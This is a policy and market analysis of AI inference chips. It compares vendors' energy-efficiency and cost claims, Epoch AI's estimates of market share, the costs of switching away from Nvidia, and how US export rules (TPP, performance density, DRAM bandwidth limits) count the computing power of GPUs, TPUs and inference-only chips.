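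Taalas says its HC1 card generates 17,000 tokens per second at about 200 watts, which works out to roughly 0.012 joules per output token. An ideal GPU that reads an 8-billion-parameter model from HBM for a single user, at 8 bits per parameter, would need about 0.37 joules, some 30 times as much. GPUs use less energy per token with a full batch. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for a 32-billion-parameter model on a B200. Dividing that by four, a crude adjustment for model size, gives 0.038 joules, so the HC1 would use about a third of the GPU's energy. The real advantage could be larger, because GPU energy use doesn't fall quite in proportion to model size, but part of it comes from the HC1 storing its parameters in fewer bits.

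Positron, an American inference-chip start-up, claims the most ordinary-looking efficiency ratio but offers the least support for it. In September 2025, Quartz reported the company's claim of three to six times better energy efficiency than Nvidia's "next-generation systems", without specifying the model, the batch size or which components the power figures covered. It is also unclear which Nvidia chip Positron was comparing against.

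Positron's claim of a threefold advantage is at least physically possible. By the earlier estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model, a chip that used no energy for memory reads would be six times as efficient as a GPU with a batch of 9 users, three times as efficient with 23, and 1.7 times as efficient with 64. At 64 users, a threefold advantage would also require arithmetic that uses less energy. A buyer would want to know which batch size Positron assumed.

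### Google's claims are about money

Google's TPUs now have outside test results, though these compare cost rather than energy use. In September, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first InferenceX results for Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. Running Qwen3.5 397B, a Chinese open model, at 100 tokens per second for each user, Ironwood's tokens cost 19 per cent less than those of Nvidia's B200 GPU and 34 per cent less than those of the later B300. Across most of the range, an Ironwood chip produced fewer tokens than either Nvidia chip, but its tokens were cheaper because the chip costs less per hour to own.

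*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan et al., 2026) extended the tests to agent workloads in November. With GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, stored at 8 bits, Ironwood delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's GPUs still beat Ironwood on that model when they used 4 bits, at some loss of accuracy. On Qwen3.5, Ironwood beat even the GB300's 4-bit runs. Nvidia engineers worked nights and weekends in response, but the company's first new submission was still well behind at most speeds.

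A lower price per token is weak evidence of lower energy use, because electricity is only one part of the cost of running a chip, and much of the price of an Nvidia GPU is Nvidia's profit margin. A TPU could cost a third less per token while using as many joules or more.

By November InferenceX included Ironwood, Jalapeño and Rubin, as well as AMD's GPUs. Shan and colleagues said results for SambaNova's chips and Amazon's Trainium AI accelerator would come soon.

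### The claims side by side

The table gives the ratios in the vendors' own terms. All except Cerebras's are for throughput per unit of power. Taalas is missing because its ratios above are estimates from its speed and power figures.

| Claimant and product | Ratio | Compared with | Workload | Power counted | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | 1.5–1.9 | GB200, GB300 | Three open models, 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, each chip at its peak | Chip's rated power | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis present |
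| OpenAI, Jalapeño | 54–104 | GB200, GB300 | The same, at the Nvidia system's fastest speed without guessing ahead | Chip's rated power | OpenAI, with SemiAnalysis present |
| NVIDIA, GB300 | up to 50 | Hopper | DeepSeek-R1 | Megawatts, from InferenceX | SemiAnalysis |
| CoreWeave, Vera Rubin | 10 | GB200 with 2025 software | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 in and 1,000 out, 150 tokens per second for each user | All site power for all GPUs | CoreWeave |
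| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | up to 30 | GB300 | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro, 160 tokens per second for each user | Provisioned megawatts | Nvidia, review pending |
| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin | over 10 | GB300 | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3, at least 50 tokens per second for each user | System power, coverage unclear | Nvidia, Rubin result provisional |
| NVIDIA, Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX | up to 35 | Apparently Blackwell | Trillion-parameter models, long inputs | Megawatts | Nvidia |
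| Cerebras, CS4 | up to 30, speed only | "GPUs" | Not given | None | Cerebras |
| Positron | 3–6 | Nvidia's "next-generation systems" | Not given | Not given | Positron |

The ratios fall into two groups. In the first, each machine runs current software at a speed it handles easily, and a new chip does about 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work per watt as a chip one generation older. This group includes Jalapeño against Blackwell, Rubin against the GB300 at up to 100 tokens per second, the MLPerf results, and Chung and colleagues' measurements of two Nvidia generations.

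Nearly all the ratios of ten or more come from comparing at a speed where the older chip can serve only a few users, from outdated software, from a model too large for the older machine, or from a mix of these. CoreWeave's tenfold gain splits fairly clearly into a factor of about two, which remains at comfortable speeds against a current GB300, and a factor of about five, which comes from the choice of comparison chip and speed.

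The large ratios are useful for comparing chips on fast services. A company that sells coding agents at 160 tokens per second to each user could serve far more customers from the same power supply with Rubin than with the GB300. But the same ratio doesn't apply to a whole industry's electricity use, because much of the work, such as summarising documents overnight, can run at low speeds in big batches, where the older chips do well.

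Nobody has yet published metered energy per token for both a rival chip in the table and the GPU it is compared with. OpenAI's 550-watt figure comes closest, but it covers only Jalapeño.

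## How much of the market have the new chips taken?

The main public estimate of the world's AI computing power covers only the largest chip designers, so it leaves out the start-ups that make inference chips. Nvidia still ships about three fifths of the computing power it counts. Google is the only rival with a large share, and its TPUs train models as well as run them. Large orders for inference chips exist so far only as agreements, mostly for 2027 and later, and most of that capacity is for companies that design their own chips.

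### Who ships the computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates shipments from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. To add up different chips, it converts each into H100-equivalents by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The peak rate of Google's Ironwood is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million Ironwoods count as about 2.3 million H100s.

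Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* gives Epoch AI's market-share figures for April to June 2026. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipment totals in the same unit, from which the shares for the end of 2025 can be calculated.

| Maker | October–December 2025, per cent | April–June 2026, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Google | 21.6 | 25.4 |
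| Amazon | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| AMD | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Huawei | 2.9 | 3.2 |

The three-point fall in Nvidia's share is too small to mean much, since most of Epoch AI's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's share has also been at least 58 per cent in every quarter since the start of 2025, so the latest figure is not obviously part of a steady decline.

Google's share of the market may have grown since June. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them from July to September. That is about 65 per cent more chips than in the previous quarter and twice the computing power, because the newer chips are more powerful. Total sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or roughly 25 per cent a quarter, according to Epoch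 AI. If the other makers kept to that pace, Google's share rose. But Nvidia was starting to ship its Rubin racks in the same months, which could have offset the gain.

Peak arithmetic is a poor guide to inference performance, which memory often limits. Epoch AI has therefore built an Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once, assuming that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs made up 50 per cent of the peak arithmetic of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, but about 73 per cent of the capacity for agents' inference. Ironwood accounted for about 14 per cent of that inference capacity.

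This result counts against the view that inference is Nvidia's weak spot. Chips score higher on the index if they have large, fast memory, fast links to other chips and low-precision arithmetic, and the GB300 has all of these. Epoch AI calculates that one GB300 can do the work of eight H200s. But the index doesn't account for the maturity of each chip's software, and a GB300 running Kimi K3 reached only about half the calculated throughput. The shares would change if other chips fell short by a larger or smaller fraction.

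Nvidia looks even more dominant when measured by revenue. Hindustan Times puts its data-centre revenue at $89 billion for the three months to July, against $16.7 billion for Broadcom's AI chips in the three months to August and $8.5 billion for AMD's data-centre business in the three months to September. Nvidia's revenue was more than five times Broadcom's, while its computing power was only about two and a half times Google's. The two comparisons measure different things, because Google pays Broadcom a supplier's price for chips it mostly uses itself, while Nvidia's customers pay full price. The New York Times estimates that Nvidia makes about 90 per cent of the chips in big AI projects, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures unless the estimate leaves out most of Google's use of its own chips.

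### Buyers that design their own chips

Google has gone furthest with its own chips, called TPUs. It held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs, and it now supplies competitors too. On its September 2026 earnings call, Broadcom said that it had delivered Ironwood in volume to Google and Anthropic and had begun shipping the TPU 8i to Google (StatementDog, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). It described both chips as optimised for inference. If they are counted as inference chips on that basis, the new chips have already taken a quarter of the market, but that quarter can't all be inference because Anthropic also trains its Claude models on TPUs.

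More TPU customers are on the way. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) describes two days in late October when OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of TPU-related computing commitments in its stock-market filing. These are mostly promises about future years. For instance, Anthropic's April agreement for five more gigawatts of TPUs starts in 2027.

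Amazon's Trainium is also in use, at Anthropic among others, but on a much smaller scale. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in July that its chip operation would bring in more than $25 billion a year as a separate business, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. That seems a little high for a 4.6 per cent share of computing power. Amazon also makes ordinary processors for its data centres, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI also says it is less confident about Trainium than about any other maker's chips.

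OpenAI's Jalapeño, the most closely watched chip built just for inference, has only just begun to ship. OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) unveiled it in June, when engineering samples were running in the laboratory, and promised deployment "at gigawatt scale" with Microsoft and other partners from 2026. On its earnings call that month, Broadcom said it expected production in late 2026 and had a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, as part of a plan for 10 gigawatts by 2029 (MarketBeat, *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). By September, SiliconANGLE reported, Broadcom had shipped some Jalapeños and saw a path to more than five gigawatts after 2027. OpenAI was by then close to sending a second generation of the chip for manufacture.

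SemiAnalysis puts the two racks of a Jalapeño system at roughly 1,260 watts per chip. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million chips, or fewer if the contract also counts the building's cooling. Broadcom shipped nearly that many TPUs in a single quarter of 2026. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, triple what it had a year earlier. If its capacity kept tripling each year, it would have about 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027, and Jalapeño would supply less than a tenth of that. Growth may well be slower, in which case Jalapeño's share would be larger.

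Meta and Microsoft also have their own AI chips, but Epoch AI leaves these out of its count because the two companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. Meta has agreed with Broadcom to deploy three gigawatts of its MTIA chips by the end of 2028. Broadcom has received the order for the first gigawatt, but deliveries won't begin until the second half of 2027. Microsoft's Maia 200 came out too late to be included in Epoch AI's comparison of what the big companies held at the end of 2025.

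### Independent makers

The start-ups, whose designs are more radical, have much less of the market. Epoch AI says that the five makers it counts account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. Cerebras, d-Matrix, SambaNova, Etched, Positron and Tenstorrent (which makes programmable AI accelerators) share the rest with Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese firms.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its staff for about $20 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much about every three weeks in mid-2026. The deal led to the Groq 3 LPX rack. In August 2026 AMD bought Taalas, which makes chips that each run a single model. Within about eight months, the two main GPU makers had obtained the technology of two of the start-ups whose designs differed most from the GPU.

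Cerebras instead went public in 2026. It is the only independent chipmaker in a tally by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan of the computing deals that the big AI laboratories have announced for 2026 or later. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) gives the figures, which the table shows beside each supplier's share of the computing power shipped in the spring.

| Supplier | Announced deals with AI labs, gigawatts | Share of those deals, per cent | Share of computing power shipped, April–June 2026, per cent |
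|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 12.11 | 28 | 62.5 |
| Custom chips with Broadcom | 10 | 23 | not counted |
| AMD | 8 | 18 | 4.1 |
| Amazon | 7 | 16 | 4.6 |
| Google | 6 | 14 | 25.4 |
| Cerebras | 0.75 | 2 | not counted |

Cerebras's 0.75 gigawatts is a large order for a young company, but it is about a sixtieth of the total. The other five independents don't appear at all. Mint reported in August that chip start-ups were raising billions of dollars from investors, but fundraising reflects what investors hope for and is weak evidence of how many chips are running.

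The two columns of shares are not a forecast that Nvidia will fall from 62.5 per cent to 28 per cent. Cembalest's list covers only the laboratories, but Nvidia also sells to cloud companies, governments and ordinary businesses. The laboratories also rent a lot of Nvidia hardware through clouds without announcing chip-specific deals. In addition, a gigawatt of one chip can produce far more tokens than a gigawatt of another. Still, the laboratories are the most demanding customers in the industry, and they have promised most of their next round of power to suppliers other than Nvidia.

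### Nvidia and AMD

AMD stands out in that table because it has 4 per cent of the computing power shipped but 18 per cent of the laboratories' announced gigawatts. Most of those gigawatts come from OpenAI's October 2025 agreement for six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations. The two companies scheduled the first gigawatt, using MI450 chips, for the second half of 2026. AMD has since launched the MI450, and its data-centre revenue in the three months to September was 97 per cent higher than a year before. The market grew at least as fast, so AMD isn't yet taking share.

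Nvidia's shipments are keeping pace with a very fast-growing market. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, a June report in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, says that Nvidia's dominance is extending from training into inference. Epoch AI's index fits that account. It also suggests that the biggest jump in inference capacity per GPU is over, since the move from the H200 to the GB300 multiplied it by eight and the move to Rubin should multiply it by about 2.2.

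### What a saved joule is worth

Vendors promote the new chips for their energy efficiency, but electricity is a small part of the cost of inference, as a rough calculation for OpenAI shows. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which was therefore about $17 billion. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, averaging about 1.2. Running 1.2 gigawatts at full power for a year uses about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents each, roughly what American industry pays, that electricity would cost $840 million, or 5 per cent of the budget. A chip that halved the energy per token would save OpenAI about 2.5 per cent of its budget, which alone would hardly justify rewriting its software.

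Energy efficiency is worth more when a site can't get more power. On the same figures, OpenAI pays about $14 billion a year for each gigawatt of computing, including about $700 million for electricity. Suppose a new chip does twice the work per kilowatt. An operator that doesn't need extra output would save half the electricity, or $350 million a year. An operator with customers waiting and no way to get more power would gain the output of another gigawatt, which would otherwise cost $14 billion a year to rent, if it were available. That is 40 times the electricity saving, though the operator wouldn't keep the whole difference because the new chips cost money too.

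Some evidence suggests that sites are the limit. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, quotes Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, telling analysts that the company "can ship significantly more" and worrying about whether customers could install the chips in time. Tan was defending a cautious forecast, though, and also mentioned supply shortages. But benchmarks have also shifted towards measuring output per unit of power. Artificial Analysis now uses agents per megawatt as the headline figure in its test for coding agents. This is the number of agents that a system can serve at once, with fast enough answers for each, per megawatt of measured power. Power-limited operators need this figure, and it is based on measured watts, whereas most of the vendors' ratios use rated watts.

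### What it costs to leave Nvidia

Buyers have to weigh the extra output against the work of moving their software to the new chips. The amount of work depends on how much low-level code a company has written. A team that writes only in PyTorch may have little to do, and Amazon says PyTorch runs on Trainium "without modification". A team with its own CUDA routines has more to do. AMD offers a tool that translates some CUDA code for its own platform, ROCm, but warns that the two platforms' tools "are not directly interchangeable". Anna Wu, an investment strategist quoted by Hindustan Times, calls the move slow and costly, and doesn't think TPUs can replace GPUs everywhere.

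Agents have raised the software requirements for new chips. A service for agents has to send each conversation to the machine that already holds its key-value cache, copy caches between machines, and move older ones to cheaper memory or disks when HBM fills up. SemiAnalysis lists about ten software packages that do parts of this. A new chip needs all of these functions to work well before it can compete for agents' traffic, however good its multipliers are.

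Most of this is a fixed cost, which largely explains who switches. If adapting and maintaining the software took a hundred engineers at $1 million a year each, the total would be about 0.6 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 computing budget. If the new chip made a third of the work 20 per cent cheaper, it would save OpenAI over a billion dollars. For a company that spends $50 million a year on computing, the same team would cost twice the whole budget. That company stays with Nvidia or rents chips that its cloud provider has already made to work. Researchers are in much the same position, since a laboratory writing a paper has no fleet of chips over which to spread the effort. Nvidia is still the default in Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which counts the chips that research papers mention.

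A large buyer can also benefit from the threat of leaving Nvidia. When Google began selling TPUs to outsiders, SemiAnalysis argued that customers gained from adopting them "even before turning one on", presumably because Nvidia offers better terms to customers who have an alternative. The threat hasn't lowered prices for every buyer. Mint reported in August that Nvidia had told some of its biggest customers to expect increases, in many cases of more than 15 per cent, on servers with its AI chips.

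Suppliers now also compete by guaranteeing customers' deals. Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Broadcom has guaranteed $30 billion of a $35 billion deal under which Anthropic leases TPUs, while Nvidia has said it would cover up to 25 per cent of a deal. Broadcom's guarantee lets lenders treat a fast-growing laboratory almost as they would treat Broadcom itself. For a customer with more demand than cash, that may matter more than a 1.5-fold gain in tokens per watt. No start-up can match such a guarantee.

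### Is inference splitting up, or is Nvidia absorbing the alternatives?

There is a decent case that inference is splitting across many kinds of chip. Prefill, long decodes for agents and instant replies to one user suit different hardware, and buyers are now ordering a mix. Anthropic uses Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips and has signed a deal for AMD's. OpenAI has added Jalapeño and AMD chips to its Nvidia fleet and will soon add TPUs. If the announced gigawatts of capacity are built, the labs will run a far more mixed fleet in 2028 than they did in 2025.

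Events so far support the view that GPU makers will absorb the competition. Nvidia bought its way into Groq's part of the market before Groq could grow large there, and AMD did the same with Taalas. Nvidia's GPUs have improved fastest on the workload where rivals hoped to beat them, and Nvidia's share of shipments has held up as shipments have multiplied across the industry.

The two accounts mostly describe different companies. Nvidia and AMD are absorbing start-ups that have good ideas but lack the customers and credit to make chips at scale. They can't absorb Google, Amazon or OpenAI, which buy chips by the gigawatt and can run enough work on their own designs to pay for the software. So the variety of chips is likely to grow while the number of companies behind them stays small, and most of those companies will still be competing for the same factories and memory.

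It is much less clear how quickly Nvidia will lose share, if it does. Jensen Huang's resignation as its chief executive in late 2026 pushed up the share prices of AMD and Broadcom, and Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought Nvidia would be less aggressive under new leadership. However, Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, pointed out that Nvidia's plans for the next several years are already largely known. Tan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to double to $115 billion over its next financial year and to double again the year after. The $115 billion is about a third of the annual revenue of Nvidia's data-centre business at its mid-2026 rate.

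## How do export rules count a chip's computing power?

US export rules measure a chip's computing power by its peak arithmetic speed, weighted by the length in bits of the numbers it multiplies. They set no limit on the tokens it produces or the electricity it uses. Since January 2026, the rules on sales to China have also counted memory bandwidth, but only to DRAM. This method works fairly well for GPUs but gives odd results for some inference chips.

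The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, keeps a list of goods that need a licence for certain destinations. AI chips come under entry 3A090. The notes to that entry name GPUs, TPUs, in-memory processors and ASICs, so a chip built only for inference is not exempt.

### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS (2023) defines as follows:

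TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Chipmakers count each one as two operations on datasheets, a multiplication and an addition, hence the factor of 2. In practice, an exporter can multiply the datasheet's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits.

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives the same TPP. The H100 has the same arithmetic speed and therefore the same TPP.

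OpenAI's Jalapeño reaches 3.4 petaflops (3,400 trillion operations per second) at 8 bits and 13.4 petaflops at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware. Those speeds give TPPs of 27,200 and 53,600. The rule uses the highest TPP across bit lengths, so Jalapeño counts as 53,600, or about 3.4 H200s.

The 4-bit score is twice as high because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the bit length. A designer can fit about four 4-bit multipliers in the space of one 8-bit multiplier, but each counts half as much toward TPP. A chip that fills the space with 4-bit multipliers therefore doubles its TPP without any more silicon. The formula uses the bit length of the longer input to the multiplication, and the figure of 53,600 is for two 4-bit inputs. If Jalapeño's 4-bit speed refers to 4-bit parameters multiplied by 8-bit data, its TPP would be 107,200.

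The rule also excludes speed gains from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. The GB300 is rated at 20 petaflops with sparsity and 15 without, so its TPP is 60,000 instead of 80,000. The rule treats the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure as the chip's peak. OpenAI's engineers plan to raise Jalapeño's clock from 1.70 to 1.80 gigahertz, which would add about 6 per cent to its TPP even if memory kept the chip from producing any more tokens.

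### Performance density and the thresholds

If TPP were the only test, a maker could cut a powerful chip into smaller ones and sell those. A quarter-size H100 would score about 3,950, below the main threshold of 4,800. The rule has a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres. That area excludes memory chips and any parts of the processor made with older, flat transistors. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. A quarter-size version would have the same density, so the rule would still control it.

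| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The number 5.92 is the density of a chip that scores 4,800 on about 811 square millimetres, roughly the maximum size for an ordinary chip. BIS presumably wanted to hold smaller chips to the same standard as full-size ones.

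The entry leaves out chips that score under 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Under an exception in the 2023 text, exporters of data-centre chips in 3A090.b can notify BIS instead of applying for a licence.

Chipmakers have designed around these measures from the start. The first version, in October 2022, covered only chips that also had a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the versions sold in uncontrolled markets, apart from slower connections and, in the H800's case, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. The 2023 thresholds drop the connection test.

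The rules still leave a gap. A data-centre chip with a score of 2,390 and an area of 814 square millimetres has a density of 2.9 and falls outside every row of the table. Nvidia designed the H20, its chip for China, to fit this gap. The four rows don't limit memory, so a designer could fill the gap with a chip for decode, which needs memory bandwidth more than arithmetic.

Suppose such a chip had Jalapeño's 15.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. It could read a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits, 220 times per second, and it would have enough arithmetic to give nine users 220 tokens per second each. An H200, with 4.8 terabytes per second, would give the same nine users about 69 tokens per second each. On paper, the uncontrolled chip would be three times as fast in decode with 15 per cent of the TPP, though it would be far slower in prefill.

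In December 2024, BIS extended its controls beyond processors to HBM sold on its own, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. Entry 3A090.c now covers stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That restricts what Chinese chipmakers can buy, but it doesn't change the TPP of a finished accelerator.

### The January 2026 limits for China

Until January 2026, BIS reviewed most applications to send these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

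The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have set the limits just above it. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes the rule as relatively narrowly tailored to these two products. Jalapeño exceeds both limits, and would exceed the TPP limit even on its 8-bit figure.

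Meeting the limits only qualifies a chip for a proper review. The exporter also has to show that the sale won't delay US customers' orders, that the buyer screens remote users, and that a US laboratory has tested samples from each shipment. For each product, the aggregate TPP of the chips sent to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the chips the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.

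Applicants must report the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP, along with its connection speed and the capacity of the DRAM in its package. BIS could use the power figure to calculate TPP per watt, but no limit depends on it. The laboratory's listed duties include confirming TPP, DRAM bandwidth, connection speed and DRAM capacity, but not power consumption.

### SRAM and the DRAM limit

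The bandwidth limit does not cover SRAM. BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the bandwidth between the processor and DRAM chips, whether or not they sit in the same package. Under the notes, traffic to DRAM over a network connection must count as either DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a maker can't leave that bandwidth uncounted. The notes contain nothing about memory on the processor itself.

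Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU holds a model's parameters in SRAM. Nvidia rates it at about 1.2 petaflops at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 9,600. That is double the control threshold, so the LPU needs a licence for China, but it is less than half of the January limit. Each LPU has about 156 terabytes per second of SRAM bandwidth, 24 times what the January rule allows for DRAM, but the rule doesn't count SRAM bandwidth.

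Other parts of the rule would probably exclude the LPU from the new policy for now. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, and Nvidia had acquired Groq's technology only weeks earlier. The amended regulation does not include this date condition and sets out only the technical limits and the certifications, but Mortlock and colleagues treat the condition as binding. If BIS relaxed it, SRAM-based chips would have to meet only the TPP limit.

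The definition is also hard to apply to chips that compute inside memory. It measures traffic between integrated circuits, and if a designer puts the processor on the same piece of silicon as the DRAM cells, there is arguably no such traffic.

Adding SRAM to the bandwidth limit would be complicated, because every GPU has SRAM caches that are much faster than its HBM. A limit low enough to cover the LPU could also cover chips that BIS is willing to license. A limit on the amount of SRAM would be easier to apply, but the LPU's 500 megabytes is not far above the 384 megabytes of the TPU 8i, which keeps most of a large model in HBM. A rule could instead limit the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the model's parameters, but software can determine which memory that is after the chip is sold.

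### What 12 million TPP buys

Some rules limit the combined computing power of many chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives Chinese companies, among others, access to more than 12 million TPP. Under BIS's instructions for licence applicants, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August, such a total is the sum of each chip's TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, converts the allowance to about 750 H100s or H200s; the more exact figure is 758. The table shows how many of each chip would fit within the allowance, and their combined memory.

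| Chip | TPP | Chips in 12 million TPP | Combined memory bandwidth, petabytes per second | Combined memory, terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 758 | 2.5 | 61 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 758 | 3.6 | 107 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 1.6 | 58 |
| Jalapeño | 53,600 | 224 | 3.4 | 52 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | 1,250 | 195 (SRAM) | 0.6 |

If the rule used Jalapeño's 8-bit speed, the allowance would cover 441 of them instead of 224.

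Comparing the H100 and H200 is the clearest test of TPP, because they have the same score but different memory. Reading 70 gigabytes of parameters and a 2-gigabyte cache for each token takes 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 15 on an H200. The H200 can therefore generate tokens up to 43 per cent faster for one user, though the rule counts the two chips as equal.

TPP tracks throughput much better when batches are large. Based on OpenAI's results for DeepSeek R1 at peak throughput, a TPP allowance filled with Jalapeños would produce about 3.1 million tokens per second, and the same allowance filled with GB300s about 3.3 million. The totals are close because arithmetic speed limits both chips when batches are large. The Jalapeños would be rated at 157 kilowatts in total and the GB300s at 280, but the allowance doesn't account for power.

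The totals diverge when each user needs fast replies. At 169 tokens per second per user, the Jalapeños produce about 1.9 million tokens per second in the same results, and the GB300s produce 33,000. Better tuning of the GB300s would narrow that gap, but even a gap one-tenth the size would be large for two fleets that the rule treats as equal.

The LPU row shows that bandwidth can be as misleading a measure as TPP. The LPUs permitted under the allowance would have more than 50 times the bandwidth of the H200s, but only 625 gigabytes of memory. One copy of Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits would take up 500 of those, leaving 125 for all users' caches combined. The H200s could hold about 200 copies. An LPU fleet would need GPUs alongside it to serve many users.

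### H100-equivalents

Researchers often count computing power in H100-equivalents instead of TPP. The unit is easier to picture, but the result depends on which specification the researcher compares. Epoch AI compares peak 8-bit speed, which makes a Jalapeño equivalent to 1.7 H100s. The figure is 3.4 by TPP and 4.6 by memory bandwidth.

On a GPU like the H200, Epoch AI's 8-bit method and TPP agree. They differ for chips that are much faster at 4 bits than at 8, which are becoming more common. Epoch AI's method probably understates what such chips add to inference, where operators routinely use 4-bit formats. TPP probably overstates what they add to training, which usually needs more bits per number.

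Some proposals for international agreements also use H100-equivalents. A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would put any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under monitoring. An unmonitored cluster could contain nine Jalapeños under the 8-bit method, but only four under TPP. A treaty therefore needs to define the unit by a formula and say which bit length applies.

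### Chips fixed to one model

Taalas's HC1, which has the parameters of one 8-billion-parameter model built into its circuits, is harder to classify. At the advertised 17,000 tokens per second for one user, with two operations per parameter for each token, the chip performs about 272 trillion operations per second. If it multiplies 8-bit data, its TPP is about 2,200 and its density is 2.7, just outside every threshold.

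But the rule uses the chip's theoretical peak, not its speed for one user. A token passes through the model's layers one after another, so most of the circuits may be idle at any moment and could work on other requests. With two tokens in the chip at once, the TPP would be about 4,400 and the HC1 would fall under 3A090.b. With three, the TPP would be about 6,500 and the HC1 would fall under 3A090.a. The same chip could be uncontrolled, lightly controlled or fully controlled, depending on what an exporter takes its peak to be.

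Even an agreed score would be little help in comparing the security risks of an H200 and an HC1. An H200 can run any model that fits in its memory and can also train new ones, whereas an HC1 runs only the model built into it, so its risk depends on which model that is. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 and never enforced, would have controlled the parameters of some advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed that control along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. If a company hardwired a dangerous model into a chip, BIS would have to judge the chip by its arithmetic speed or rely on its powers over particular buyers and uses.

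### Other ways to count

BIS has replaced a measure of computing power before. Until 2006 it rated computers by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reports that officials from four departments concluded that this formula had not kept up with changes in computer design. It treated ordinary machines built from cheap microprocessors the same as specialised vector supercomputers, which mattered more for security. The officials also noted that it counted operations on short numbers. The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts 64-bit arithmetic and gives vector processors more weight. AI has since made short numbers important again, and a chip's 4-bit speed can now determine its TPP.

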